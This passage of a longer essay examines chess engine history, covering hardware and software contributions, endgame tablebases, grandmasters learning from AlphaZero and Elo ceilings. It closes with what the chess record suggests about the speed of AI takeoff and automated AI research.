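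The answer also depends on the unit. According to hippke, Rebel needed 21 seconds a move to play level with Stockfish 13 at 0.026 seconds, so the better program was equivalent to about 800 times as much computing power. The computer had become about 200 times as fast. In doublings, software contributed 9.6 and hardware 7.6, so hardware's share was 44%. The factor of 800 applies only at Rebel's level of play. Christiano's second match, with enough time for Rebel to equal Stockfish at full strength, would probably give a larger factor, but hippke did not run it.

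The period covered is just as important. Rebel 6 was already above master level, and engines were better than the best humans for more than half of the time between Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13. The 23% therefore applies mostly to superhuman engines.

### The years before 1997

Nobody appears to have run a proper swap for the years when machines went from beginner to champion. Few of the old programs survive in a form that runs on modern computers. One reader of Christiano's post asked Harry Nelson, who co-wrote Cray Blitz, for the version that won the 1983 world championship, but Nelson no longer had the code. The oldest version available dates from 1989. The reader also found a later rewrite of Kaissa, the Soviet program of the 1970s.

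Software clearly mattered early, as Mac Hack VI's lead over Bernstein's program at almost the same speed and HiTech's gains on unchanged hardware show.

Speed must still have accounted for much of the gain, because Deep Blue searched about 20 million times as many positions a second as Bernstein's program. With good alpha-beta pruning, that speedup allows a search 9.4 plies deeper. At 200 rating points a ply, the extra depth adds about 1,900 points, nearly the whole gap between a rating of 800 and Kasparov's.

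But Bernstein's program did not have alpha-beta. Without it, the same increase in speed adds only 4.7 plies to a full-width search, or about 950 points. The other 950 points required both the faster computer and the better method, and there is no correct way to divide them between the two. Hardware's share of the gain was therefore probably at least half, but only because programmers had found a search that could use the speed.

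### Could programmers have found the ideas sooner?

A reader of Laskos's post argued that some software progress should be credited to hardware, because fast computers let programmers play thousands of test games. Laskos disagreed. He wrote that programmers could have played very fast test games on the processors of the early 1980s, and that it was their own fault they only began doing so in large numbers around 2005.

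He is probably right about large improvements. It takes roughly 600 games to distinguish a 20-point improvement from chance. Suppose each engine examines two million positions per move, as developers might have it do today, and a game lasts 40 moves a side. Crafty examined 20,000 positions a second on a 90 MHz Pentium, and at that speed 600 games would take about eight weeks. If the engines examined a tenth as many positions per move, the games would take less than a week.

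A small improvement, however, takes many more games to detect. A change worth two points needs about 60,000, which would have taken one Pentium 15 years to play at the slower setting and would take about five days on the processor that Hyatt used 15 years later. Much of Stockfish's progress consists of changes this small, so programmers of the 1990s could not have made that progress in the same way, even if they had thought of every idea.

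Some ideas are also useful only on a fast computer. Another reader asked whether a programmer from the future could have dominated with a home computer of the 1980s. Dann Corbit replied that one easily could, because modern pruning had cut the factor by which work grows with each ply from about six to two. Hippke's results with a slowed-down Stockfish 8 support Corbit's claim for the fastest machines of that decade. Stockfish was rated about 2,240 when examining 8,500 positions a move. That is roughly Belle's level, but Belle could examine nearly 29 million positions in three minutes.

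The advantage of better programs may have been small at the speed of Mac Hack VI. Extending hippke's curve to Mac Hack's 1,800 positions a move gives Stockfish a rating of about 1,500, close to Mac Hack's own. The curve probably underestimates Stockfish at that speed, but clever pruning can save little in such a small search. Better programs from the 1980s onwards could probably have brought the crossing forward by several years, but they would have helped much less in the 1960s.

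## How far beyond human understanding does perfect play lie?

Perfect play is known for certain only in positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and in some positions with eight. Endgame tablebases cover these positions with computed tables that give the exact result and the best move for each one. Some of the wins take hundreds of moves that grandmasters cannot explain. No tables exist for positions with more pieces, and the best engines still make mistakes there that change the result of a game.

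### Working backwards from checkmate

An engine searches forwards from the position on the board, while a tablebase program starts from the end of the game. For king and queen against king, it lists every possible arrangement of the pieces, about 37,000 if mirror images count as one. It then finds all the checkmates and works back one ply at a time. The table shows one chain of positions.

| Step | To move | White | Black king | Result |
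|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | King c6, queen b7 | b8 | Checkmate |
| 2 | White | King c6, queen f7 | b8 | Mate in one, queen to b7 |
| 3 | Black | King c6, queen f7 | c8 | Lost, since the king can go only to b8 or d8 and White mates on either |
| 4 | White | King c5, queen f7 | c8 | Mate in two, starting with king to c6 |

The program marks a position with White to move as won if at least one move leads to a position already marked as lost for Black. It marks a position with Black to move as lost only if every legal move leads to a White win. When a pass over the list adds no new marks, every unmarked position is a draw. The results are exact because the program uses no evaluation function.

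Captures and promotions lead to other endings, which the program must solve first. Lichess' *Op1* gives the example of rook and three pawns against rook and one pawn. Solving it correctly requires 175 other eight-piece endings, because each pawn may promote to any of four pieces. If the program considered only promotions to queens, it would need just eight endings, but some results would be wrong.

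Tables measure the length of a win in several ways. Distance to mate is the number of moves to checkmate. Distance to conversion is the number of moves to checkmate or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win, whichever comes first. Suppose White can either take a rook and mate on the third move, or ignore the rook and mate on the second. Taking the rook is better by distance to conversion but worse by distance to mate.

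Distance to zeroing counts the moves until a capture or pawn move that keeps the win. Its name comes from the fifty-move rule, which lets either player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Each capture or pawn move resets that count to zero. A player who follows either of the other two measures may run into this rule and draw a position that could have been won. In 1988 FIDE allowed 75 moves in six endings because tables had shown that 50 were not always enough, but it dropped the exceptions in 1992.

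### From four pieces to eight

Ken Thompson tabulated the queen against rook ending for Belle in the 1970s. He later produced tables for five-piece endings and for all six-piece endings without pawns. By 2005, Eugene Nalimov's format covered every six-piece ending. Vladimir Makhnychev and Victor Zakharov of Moscow State University finished the seven-piece tables on the Lomonosov supercomputer in July and August 2012, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Lomonosov Tablebases*. The tables omit a few very one-sided endings.

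The smaller Syzygy tables, in a format designed by Ronald de Man, store distance to zeroing instead of distance to mate. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that Bojun Guo needed five months to generate the seven-piece set in 2018 on two machines, one with more than a terabyte of memory.

| Pieces | Positions | Distance-to-mate tables | Syzygy tables | Longest mate, in moves | Longest conversion, in moves |
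|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 125 million | 27 MB | 4 MB | 43 | 33 |
| 5 | 26 billion | 7 GB | 1 GB | 127 | 115 |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 1.2 TB | 160 GB | 262 | 243 |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 140 TB | 18 TB | 549 | 517 |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | None | About 2,000 TB (estimate) | Unknown | 584 so far |

Kryukov (2026), in *Tablebase suggestion*, counts 87 trillion positions in the largest eight-piece ending (rook, bishop, knight and pawn against bishop and knight). That is a fifth of the total for all seven-piece endings.

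In 2025 Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist, and Niklas Fiekas of Lichess put part of the eight-piece set online. It covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until something is captured, and a capture leaves seven pieces, which the older tables cover. Bourzutschky and Fiekas could therefore solve these positions without solving the rest. These positions make up only 1.3% of eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games, because a game starts with eight such pairs of pawns and at least one pair often survives.

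The files take up 69 terabytes, and Bourzutschky sent them across the Atlantic on three hard drives. Lichess describes the full eight-piece set as "not on the horizon", although de Man estimated in 2020 that it would become affordable within five to ten years. Other programmers have begun to check the eight-piece results. One, in the forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, wrote a separate program whose statistics for four knights against two rooks matched Bourzutschky's exactly.

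### Walter Browne's two attempts

Thompson's table for queen against rook led to an early test of how well a grandmaster could cope with perfect defence. Players had assumed that the rook must stay close to its king, or the queen would soon attack both at once and win the rook. The table showed that the rook could often leave its king safely and harass White from the side, surviving for up to 31 moves.

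In 1978 (some accounts say 1977) Thompson challenged Walter Browne, the US champion, to win with the queen while Belle defended using the table. According to Regan, Browne failed at first, studied the ending at length, then tried again and captured the rook on move 50, the last move allowed by the fifty-move rule. Perfect play never needs more than 31 moves, so he took at least 19 more than necessary.

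### Wins of more than 500 moves

In 1991, Lewis Stiller found the longest six-piece win, with rook and knight against two knights. The first capture comes after 243 moves and checkmate after 262.

The record distance to mate with seven pieces is 549 moves, though some sources give the record as 545 or 517. Haworth (2013), in *Chess Endgame Records*, lists the 549-move mate (1,097 plies), with queen and pawn against rook, bishop and knight. In ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), Bourzutschky explains that White promotes the pawn to a knight after only six moves, and that the real difficulty starts there. Chessdom gives 545 moves for a position with Black to move, which Regan counts as 1,088 plies. That is nine plies fewer than Haworth's figure, about the length of the phase before the promotion. Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval announced the 517-move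 figure in 2006. It is the distance to conversion in the ending with the extra knight, so it is the better measure of how long the hard part lasts.

The records for six and seven pieces were each about double the previous one, so researchers expected an eight-piece win of more than 1,000 moves. Bourzutschky has examined the eight-piece endings without pawns, and the longest conversion he found takes 584 moves. An ending with pawns could still be longer.

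The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé played through Stiller's long wins and concluded that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before. He compared it to hearing the meaning of life explained in Estonian. Regan reports a general view that many six-piece wins are too subtle for people to carry out.

But people can understand some very long wins. Two knights can need 115 moves to beat a pawn, and the composer Alexei Troitsky had analysed that ending in depth long before computers could. The tables confirmed much of his work. Experts did worse with two bishops against a knight. According to an analysis from 1851, the defender could draw by setting up a fortress, but the tables show that the bishops generally win, though it can take up to 66 moves to reach the first capture.

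The longest wins may have no short explanation. Regan points out that the rules of chess fit on a postcard, yet the seven-piece tables fill 140 terabytes. Mathematicians have proved that on an N-by-N board, without a fifty-move rule, the time needed to compute perfect play grows exponentially with N. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the ordinary board has no shortcut either.

World champions also miss wins and draws in endings far more natural than these. In 1976 Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew a position that the eight-piece tables show as a win for White. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match against Anatoly Karpov, Kasparov missed the only drawing move, a bishop retreat to the corner. According to Lichess, analysts took about 30 years to establish convincingly that it drew, and the first program able to settle the question appeared in 2012.

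### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Some researchers have studied whether strong players can learn ideas from an engine. AlphaZero is a natural choice because it learned chess by playing against itself, without being taught human principles. It still arrived at many of them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found strong matches between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations.

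Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not already have. The network turns each position into thousands of internal numbers, and the researchers assumed that a weighted sum of those numbers could represent a concept. They took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse one that it rejected. They then looked for the weights v that solve

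minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's internal numbers after t plies of the preferred and rejected lines. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong throughout the preferred line as in the rejected line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the total size of the weights, sets most of them to zero and keeps the concept simple. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

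Most of the results were useless or already familiar. The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because positions from human games could account for those concepts at least as well as positions from AlphaZero's games.

The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* names the four grandmasters who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles and then solved new ones based on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were.

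In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained what it achieved.

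Before the training, the four players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%). Afterwards they found it in 24 of 51 (47%). Treating the puzzles as independent gives a 95% range of about 4 to 40 percentage points for the improvement. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern of rises and falls would have a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, chance alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

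The players may have improved without learning the particular concepts. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the training may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. The new puzzles may also have been easier. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, which nobody has proved to be the best move.

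The filtering also limits what the study shows about the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge, because the players saw only ideas that another network had learned from examples. The study did not test anything like a 500-move endgame either. But it does suggest that people can understand some engine moves that are unfamiliar to them.

### Do draws put a ceiling on ratings?

A tablebase result is a proof, provided the program that computed it had no errors, whereas even the strongest engine's score is an estimate. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes an endgame that an engine rates as only slightly better for Black, though the tables show that Black wins. Nobody can check an engine this way in positions with more pieces than the tables cover.

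Regan argues that draws nevertheless limit how much higher than today's engines any player could be rated. Suppose an engine could draw a fraction d of its games against every possible opponent, including a perfect one. It would then score at least d/2 per game. Under the Elo formula, an opponent x points stronger would hold it to exactly that score if

x = 400 × log₁₀((2 − d) / d)

An engine rated 3,600 that could draw half its games against any opponent would score at least 0.25 per game. This would limit an opponent's rating lead to 400 × log₁₀(3), or 191 points, so no opponent could earn a rating above 3,791 by playing it.

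| Games drawn against a perfect player | Most that the perfect player could be ahead |
|---|---|
| 2% | 798 points |
| 10% | 512 points |
| 50% | 191 points |
| 90% | 35 points |

The engine might have to vary its moves at random, because an opponent that could predict every reply could prepare a line that beats it. The argument also holds only if the starting position is a draw, which nearly all experts believe but nobody has proved.

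*Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026) puts the ceiling at around 4,000 Elo but gives no calculation. In reply, one reader estimated 3,700 to 3,800 by extrapolating from draw rates around 2010. Both estimates depend on the choice of rating list, and Stockfish 18 is already at 4,103 on CCRL's Chess960 list.

Draws become more common as engines search more deeply, as Heinz found with Fritz. In the 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8, 839 games were drawn. But a draw rate against one strong opponent can't be used as d. Putting 84% into Regan's formula would place the ceiling just 56 points above Stockfish 8, yet by its developers' figures Stockfish 11 was 150 points stronger than that version. Those figures may be inflated, but the simpler explanation is that AlphaZero missed wins that a better player would have found. A draw also doesn't show that either side played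 perfectly, because in many drawn positions a player can make several weak moves and still draw.

Better evidence comes from games that start with one side already ahead. *Tablebase suggestion* (2026) includes a test of 50,000 games between two copies of Stockfish, only one of which could use six-piece tables. The copy without them scored 49.8%, so the tables made no measurable difference. Stockfish probably already plays such endings well enough and makes its serious mistakes earlier, with more pieces on the board.

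The same test shows that it does make such mistakes. The copies played each opening twice, swapping colours, and in 10,651 of the 25,000 pairs White did better in one game than in the other. Each opening has only one correct result, so at least one game in each of those pairs, or at least 21% of all the games, contained a mistake that changed the outcome. The test exaggerates how often this would happen in a normal game, because its openings gave one side an advantage of about a pawn, close to the border between a win and a draw. Each copy also had only ten seconds for the whole game plus a tenth of a second per move.

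## What does the chess record say about the speed of future AI progress?

People who study the risks of AI call the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far above it "takeoff". They disagree about whether it would last days, years or decades. Chess engines have already done this in their own field, so chess has become a standard example in the debate. The chess record is good evidence that machines can take decades to cross the human range in a skill. It is much weaker evidence about how long general-purpose AI would take, because computing power for AI has been growing far faster than it did for chess and chess engines did not do the research that improved them.

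### From the village idiot to Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a long horizontal line. A mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein are all near its left end, the last two close together. He argues that the two humans' brains have the same parts and differ at most by minor genetic "engine tweaks", while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

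The essay compares brain designs and gives no timetable. Scott Alexander spells out the conclusion about speed in his Slate Star Codex blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, he writes, then for all anyone knows it could reach an ordinary person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. Alexander had found this convincing, but he thought Katja Grace's data on chess and other fields was evidence against it.

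Inferring the speed of AI progress from brain design assumes that two minds with similar designs take similar effort to build. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives a reason to doubt this. Each generation of people has new harmful mutations, so some brains will work worse than others however hard it is to design a good one. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, even if the machine was hard to design. A brain-dead person's brain often has much the same architecture as a healthy one, yet nobody would expect a few tweaks to take an AI from the first brain's level of ability to the second's.

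Chess can test only the last part of Yudkowsky's line, because mice and chimpanzees don't play chess. The first complete programs already played at about beginner level, and machines took another 40 or 49 years to pass the best humans.

### The case for a slow crossing

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, used chess as her main example of AI moving slowly through the range of human ability. Chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better players. Backgammon programs took about two decades, and Go programs were still moving through the human range. Machine translation and self-driving cars also seemed to her to be progressing gradually. The few clear cases she knew of where machines crossed the range within years were easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic. She concluded that a general AI would probably take some time to go from being as competent as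 a minimum-wage worker to being as competent as an AI researcher. If it combined many narrow skills that each crossed the human range at a different time, its overall ability would probably not rise much faster than the separate skills did.

AI Impacts also cites checkers. One program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and another beat the second-highest-rated player in history in 1994. Its fastest case is the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where machines went from the level of a weaker champion to better than the best in two or three years, though this covers only the top of the human range. AI Impacts acknowledges that the examples it knows most about are board games. Its later study of chess found no sudden jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

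Alexander suggested that machines may spend a long time among human players, even if the human range is narrow, because a program can be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, which puts its overall level in between. This fits the games in which Levy and Kramnik steered programs into closed positions. Alexander still found it surprising that the average landed in the human range so often. One of his readers replied that people hold contests with machines only in fields where both have a chance, which excludes tasks such as compiling spreadsheets.

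A reader of Grace's post raised a better objection. The best chess players are talented and have also trained for years, while beginners have not. Much of the gap between them may therefore come from training, in which case a wide range of chess ratings is compatible with a narrow range of general intelligence. AI Impacts also says that general intelligence may behave differently because training affects it less. The objection makes chess a poor measure of the distance from the village idiot to Einstein, but it matters less for predicting when machines will overtake skilled workers, who have also trained.

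### What a 20-year lead in software was worth

Paul Christiano uses chess to study how software improves with effort and time. If AI systems took over AI research, the effort going into software could multiply very quickly, and the speed of takeoff would depend on how much improvement that effort produced. For this reason, he offered a prize in 2021 for matches between old and new engines. He claimed only that chess had an unusually long history and an unusually clear measure of performance, not that it was the field most relevant to future AI.

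Christiano put numbers on this that December, during the debate over an essay by Yudkowsky on forecasting AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reprints the comment under his name. He used graphs by hippke to compare Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion, with Stockfish 8. He estimated that a team with modern software could have won the 1995 championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing the winner used, and that a team with modern hardware and the old software could have won for far less than a thousandth of the cost.

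The 50-fold figure agrees with hippke's tests of Stockfish 8 at reduced speed. Stockfish played at a rating of 2,439 when it examined 17,000 positions a move, slightly above Rebel 6's 2,415 in 1996. At the speed hippke lists for a 75 MHz Pentium, Stockfish would have examined about 1.1 million positions in three minutes, or 65 times as many as it needed to match Rebel 6.

The direct match between Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 gave a much larger factor, about 800. But Stockfish 13 used a neural network, and Christiano had deliberately excluded neural networks from his comparison. Stockfish 8 may also have played better at low speeds than its self-play ratings suggest, in which case the factor of 50 is too low.

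If computing power for a given price grew by 48% a year, as Thompson and colleagues estimate, a 50-fold saving was worth

log 50 / log 1.48 ≈ 10 years

of waiting for cheaper computers. By this estimate, a team with software from 20 years in the future would have been about ten years ahead of its rivals. Hippke's estimate of when a home computer running Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov implies a similar lead.

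Those figures apply to the level of play of the 1990s. Christiano pointed out that software looks far more important for reaching the level of 2015, because nobody could have reached it by giving an old engine more computing power. He also thought the ratio would be much more extreme for Deep Blue, whose hardware was much larger than a PC's.

### Did people choose chess because its record is smooth?

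When Christiano announced his prize, one reader objected that he was selecting for slow progress, because only problems that nobody solved quickly and that had no breakthroughs have long, smooth records. The reader wrote that in other fields a single paper had cut the computing required by 20 orders of magnitude.

Christiano accepted that work on board games began early because programmers had an obvious and simple way to start. He knew of very few cases of such a large breakthrough on a problem that people already cared about. He also argued that the chess record is clean mainly because of how progress is measured. Chess has kept the same rules and the same kind of score, while researchers in image classification keep moving to harder tests, which makes their progress harder to plot as one line.

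Grace's 2013 survey is a partial check on the selection, because it covered six fields. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it to inform the debate on whether AI could rapidly improve itself, and MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* summarises the rates. Programs that solve logical satisfiability problems improved by 5 to 15% a year in competitions, which would make them about 3 to 16 times as good after 20 years. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation, roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware, which would make them about a million times as fast after 20 years. Christiano's 50-fold figure for chess lies between the two. The comparison is loose, because the optimisation programs ran on modern problems that may favour newer methods, and MIRI says that mixed integer programming drew attention because of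 its large gains. But the rates vary too widely for any one field's rate to be treated as normal for software.

A change of method could also break any trend. Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), describes chess search as an early way of turning computing power into ability. Programmers wrote a search, ran it and got a move. Later methods learned from large amounts of data, and the current ones train a huge network before anyone uses it. He is sure that more such changes will come but doubts that anyone can predict when.

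Chess engines were already far above the best humans when they adopted trained networks, and Stockfish's new network caused no unusual jump on SSDF's list. Go programs were still below the professionals when they made the same change, after three decades of improving by about one stone (one step of handicap) a year. As late as September 2015, according to Slate Star Codex, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by 4–1. Go programs therefore improved slowly through most of the human range and then very quickly near the top of it, and a forecaster relying on chess would not have expected the final speedup.

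### The calendar and the rating scale

How long the climb from beginner to Kasparov's level takes also depends on how fast computers improve. On the line fitted by Thompson and colleagues, the climb corresponds to about 8.5 tenfold increases in speed, or 60 years at the average pace for chess programs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that pace, 8.5 tenfold increases would take 14 years, about a quarter of the time. This is an illustration and not a forecast, because search speed and training computation are different things, and nobody knows how many tenfold increases other skills require.

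Ability might also rise faster with each doubling of computing power than it did in chess. Grace compared a figure of 30 to 60 rating points per doubling of hardware with a rough estimate for doubling the size of the human brain. Brain size varies between people by about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. If brain size has a correlation of one third with intelligence, a doubling corresponds to about two standard deviations of intelligence, which she converted to some 300 rating points. At that rate, the 2,051 points from beginner to Kasparov would take seven doublings, compared with 34 at 60 points per doubling. Grace calls each correlation problematic. The calculation also extends small differences between people to brains twice the normal size, and it assumes that brain size causes all of the correlated difference.

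The choice of rating scale affects whether the record looks steady at all. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), the computer scientist Ed Felten discusses an alternative he calls ExpElo, which raises a constant to the power of the Elo rating. It predicts results from the ratio of two ratings instead of their difference, and its predictions are identical. In one version a player's strength is

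S = 10^(Elo/400)

and the expected score against an opponent is S divided by the sum of the two players' strengths. A gain of 50 Elo points a year then becomes growth of 33% a year. By this measure Kasparov at his peak was about 134,000 times as strong as a beginner.

Felten argued from the linear rise in Elo ratings that exponential growth in computing power produces less than exponential growth in ability. He defended Elo as the natural scale because chess officials had chosen it and the US federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. These reasons show that Elo is convenient for ranking people, but not that equal steps on it represent equal amounts of intelligence. One reader objected that chess results only put players in order, so any numbers assigned to them are arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably right for chess, but that other tasks have a natural measure,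 such as the share of images a program gets wrong.

The number of years between two human levels doesn't depend on the scale, because a program passes Kasparov on the same day on any scale, but the size of a jump does. AI Impacts assumed a straight line in Elo when it measured the 2008 jump at about four years of progress. With a straight line fitted to S instead, the same jump would equal more than 100 years of progress at the earlier average rate. A straight line is a poor choice for a quantity that grows by a third every year, but the example shows how much the finding of steady progress relies on Elo.

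Felten also expected the ratings to level off within a few years, because he thought perfect play would rate around 3,600. Gains have slowed on several lists since 2020, although engines have passed 3,600 on some of them. If engines are nearing perfect play, the slowdown comes from a limit of chess and isn't evidence that AI in general is slowing.

### How a steady rise changes results

AI's effects on people and jobs depend on its results, which can change quickly even when ratings climb at a constant pace. A program rated 200 points below a player has an expected score of 24% against that player. To reach 76%, it must gain 400 points, which takes ten years at 40 points a year and eight years at 50. The table extends the calculation in both directions.

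| Program's rating compared with the player's | Program's expected score | Time from equality at 40 points a year | Time from equality at 50 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 below | 3% | 15 years before | 12 years before |
| 400 below | 9% | 10 years before | 8 years before |
| 200 below | 24% | 5 years before | 4 years before |
| Equal | 50% | – | – |
| 200 above | 76% | 5 years after | 4 years after |
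| 400 above | 91% | 10 years after | 8 years after |
| 600 above | 97% | 15 years after | 12 years after |

If the program gains 50 rating points a year, its score against the player rises by about one percentage point in the year after it is 600 rating points behind, but by seven in the year after the two are equal. A player who watched only the results would see almost no progress for a long time and then a rapid change.

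The change is faster still if only the winner of a long match matters. In a 20-game match with about half the games drawn, a program 100 points weaker than its opponent has about a 2% chance of winning the match, and one 100 points stronger has about a 96% chance. Programs improving at a steady rate gain those 200 points in four or five years.

Some recent writing on AI and jobs uses the chess record in this way. Conffab's *Horses* (2025) reproduces part of an essay that compares AI with the steam engine. Engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, yet 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. A set of notes on the same essay, *step changes from steady progress*, gives chess as a parallel. Chess engines gained about 50 rating points a year, which was enough to take a grandmaster from winning 90% of games against them to losing 90% within a decade.

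The principle is right, but the change takes longer than a decade. A computer must gain 763 rating points to go from scoring 10% against a player to scoring 90%, which takes about 15 years at 50 points a year. Judging by SSDF's list, computers made this change against a grandmaster rated 2,500 between roughly 1991 and 2006.

The same essay includes a much faster example, a chart of how many technical questions people and AI answered each month at the AI company Anthropic. The AI's answers began to rise sharply in October 2024 and outnumbered the human ones by early 2025, within about half a year. The chart does not measure the quality of the answers, and it covers only one company, which builds AI. Human answers fell only gradually, so many of the AI's answers were probably to questions that would not otherwise have gone to a colleague. Even so, nothing in the chess record changed so quickly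 at the human level, and the pace of chess should not be taken as normal for current AI.

### Software gains that depend on computing power

The value of better software depends on how much computing power it gets, a difficulty that Christiano met in chess and that studies of language models have also found. An earlier estimate held that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which ideas had produced the gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular changes and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same performance.

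Most of the changes the researchers tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two each. Together with estimates from other studies, the gains at small scale came to less than 100-fold. The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, with the transformer, the design that Leela's developers also adopted. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. By extending this trend, the researchers estimated a 77-fold advantage at the amounts of computation used in 2017.

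The study's estimate for 2023 is a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text. The value of both changes grows with the amount of computation. The estimates are uncertain because the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extrapolate from them to vastly more computation. The study also covers ideas only up to 2023, so it leaves out most of the later work on reasoning models.

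Alpha-beta pruning shows the same effect, and its size can be calculated exactly. With 35 moves per position and perfect ordering, pruning reduces the positions at the end of a two-ply search from 1,225 to 69, a factor of about 18. In a six-ply search, the factor is about 21,000. A programmer in 1957 whose computer could search only two plies would have found pruning useful, but far less so than a programmer whose faster computer could search deeper.

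Astral Codex Ten reports that Mark Xu suggested a general explanation in the debate that followed Yudkowsky's essay. In his view, each method improves with more computing power within a certain range, above which the gains become small. New methods help partly by raising the upper limit. Vanessa Kosoy had asked whether a 1960s chatbot with enough computing power could compete with a modern language model. On Xu's account it could not, but much of the modern model's advantage would still come from computing power that the older method could not use.

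If past software gains depended on growing computing power, a takeoff driven by software alone, in which AI researchers improve AI on a fixed stock of computers, would be slower than a simple projection of those gains suggests. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could also slow progress in algorithms. They add that researchers may overlook an important idea if its advantage barely shows in small experiments.

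### Engines did not run their own research

AI Impacts accepts that past crossing times are less informative if future AI improves itself, since progress could then speed up as the AI gets better. The chess record isn't evidence for or against that possibility, because a stronger chess engine is no better at writing chess programs. People supplied nearly all of the ideas, and the number of people and the speed at which they worked did not rise with the engines' ratings.

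AlphaZero came closest to improving itself, since it crossed the whole human range within nine hours of training. But people designed its learning method, and AlphaZero never changed it. The training also took place six decades after the first complete program and relied on specialised chips that earlier programmers did not have.

History is a poor guide to what a sudden increase in research effort would do. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who took part in the 2021 debate, noted that the computing power available for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour had grown by only a few. Computing power therefore explains more of the past gains. A feedback loop would instead multiply labour, perhaps by more than it has grown in the field's entire history.

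Stockfish's development suggests that testing is one limit on how much automated researchers would help. Its programmers need tens of thousands of games to confirm a typical small gain. Testing a thousand times as many ideas of the same quality would take a thousand times as many games. Automated researchers could reduce that number by choosing better ideas or designing more efficient tests, but the chess record contains no case from which to estimate by how much.
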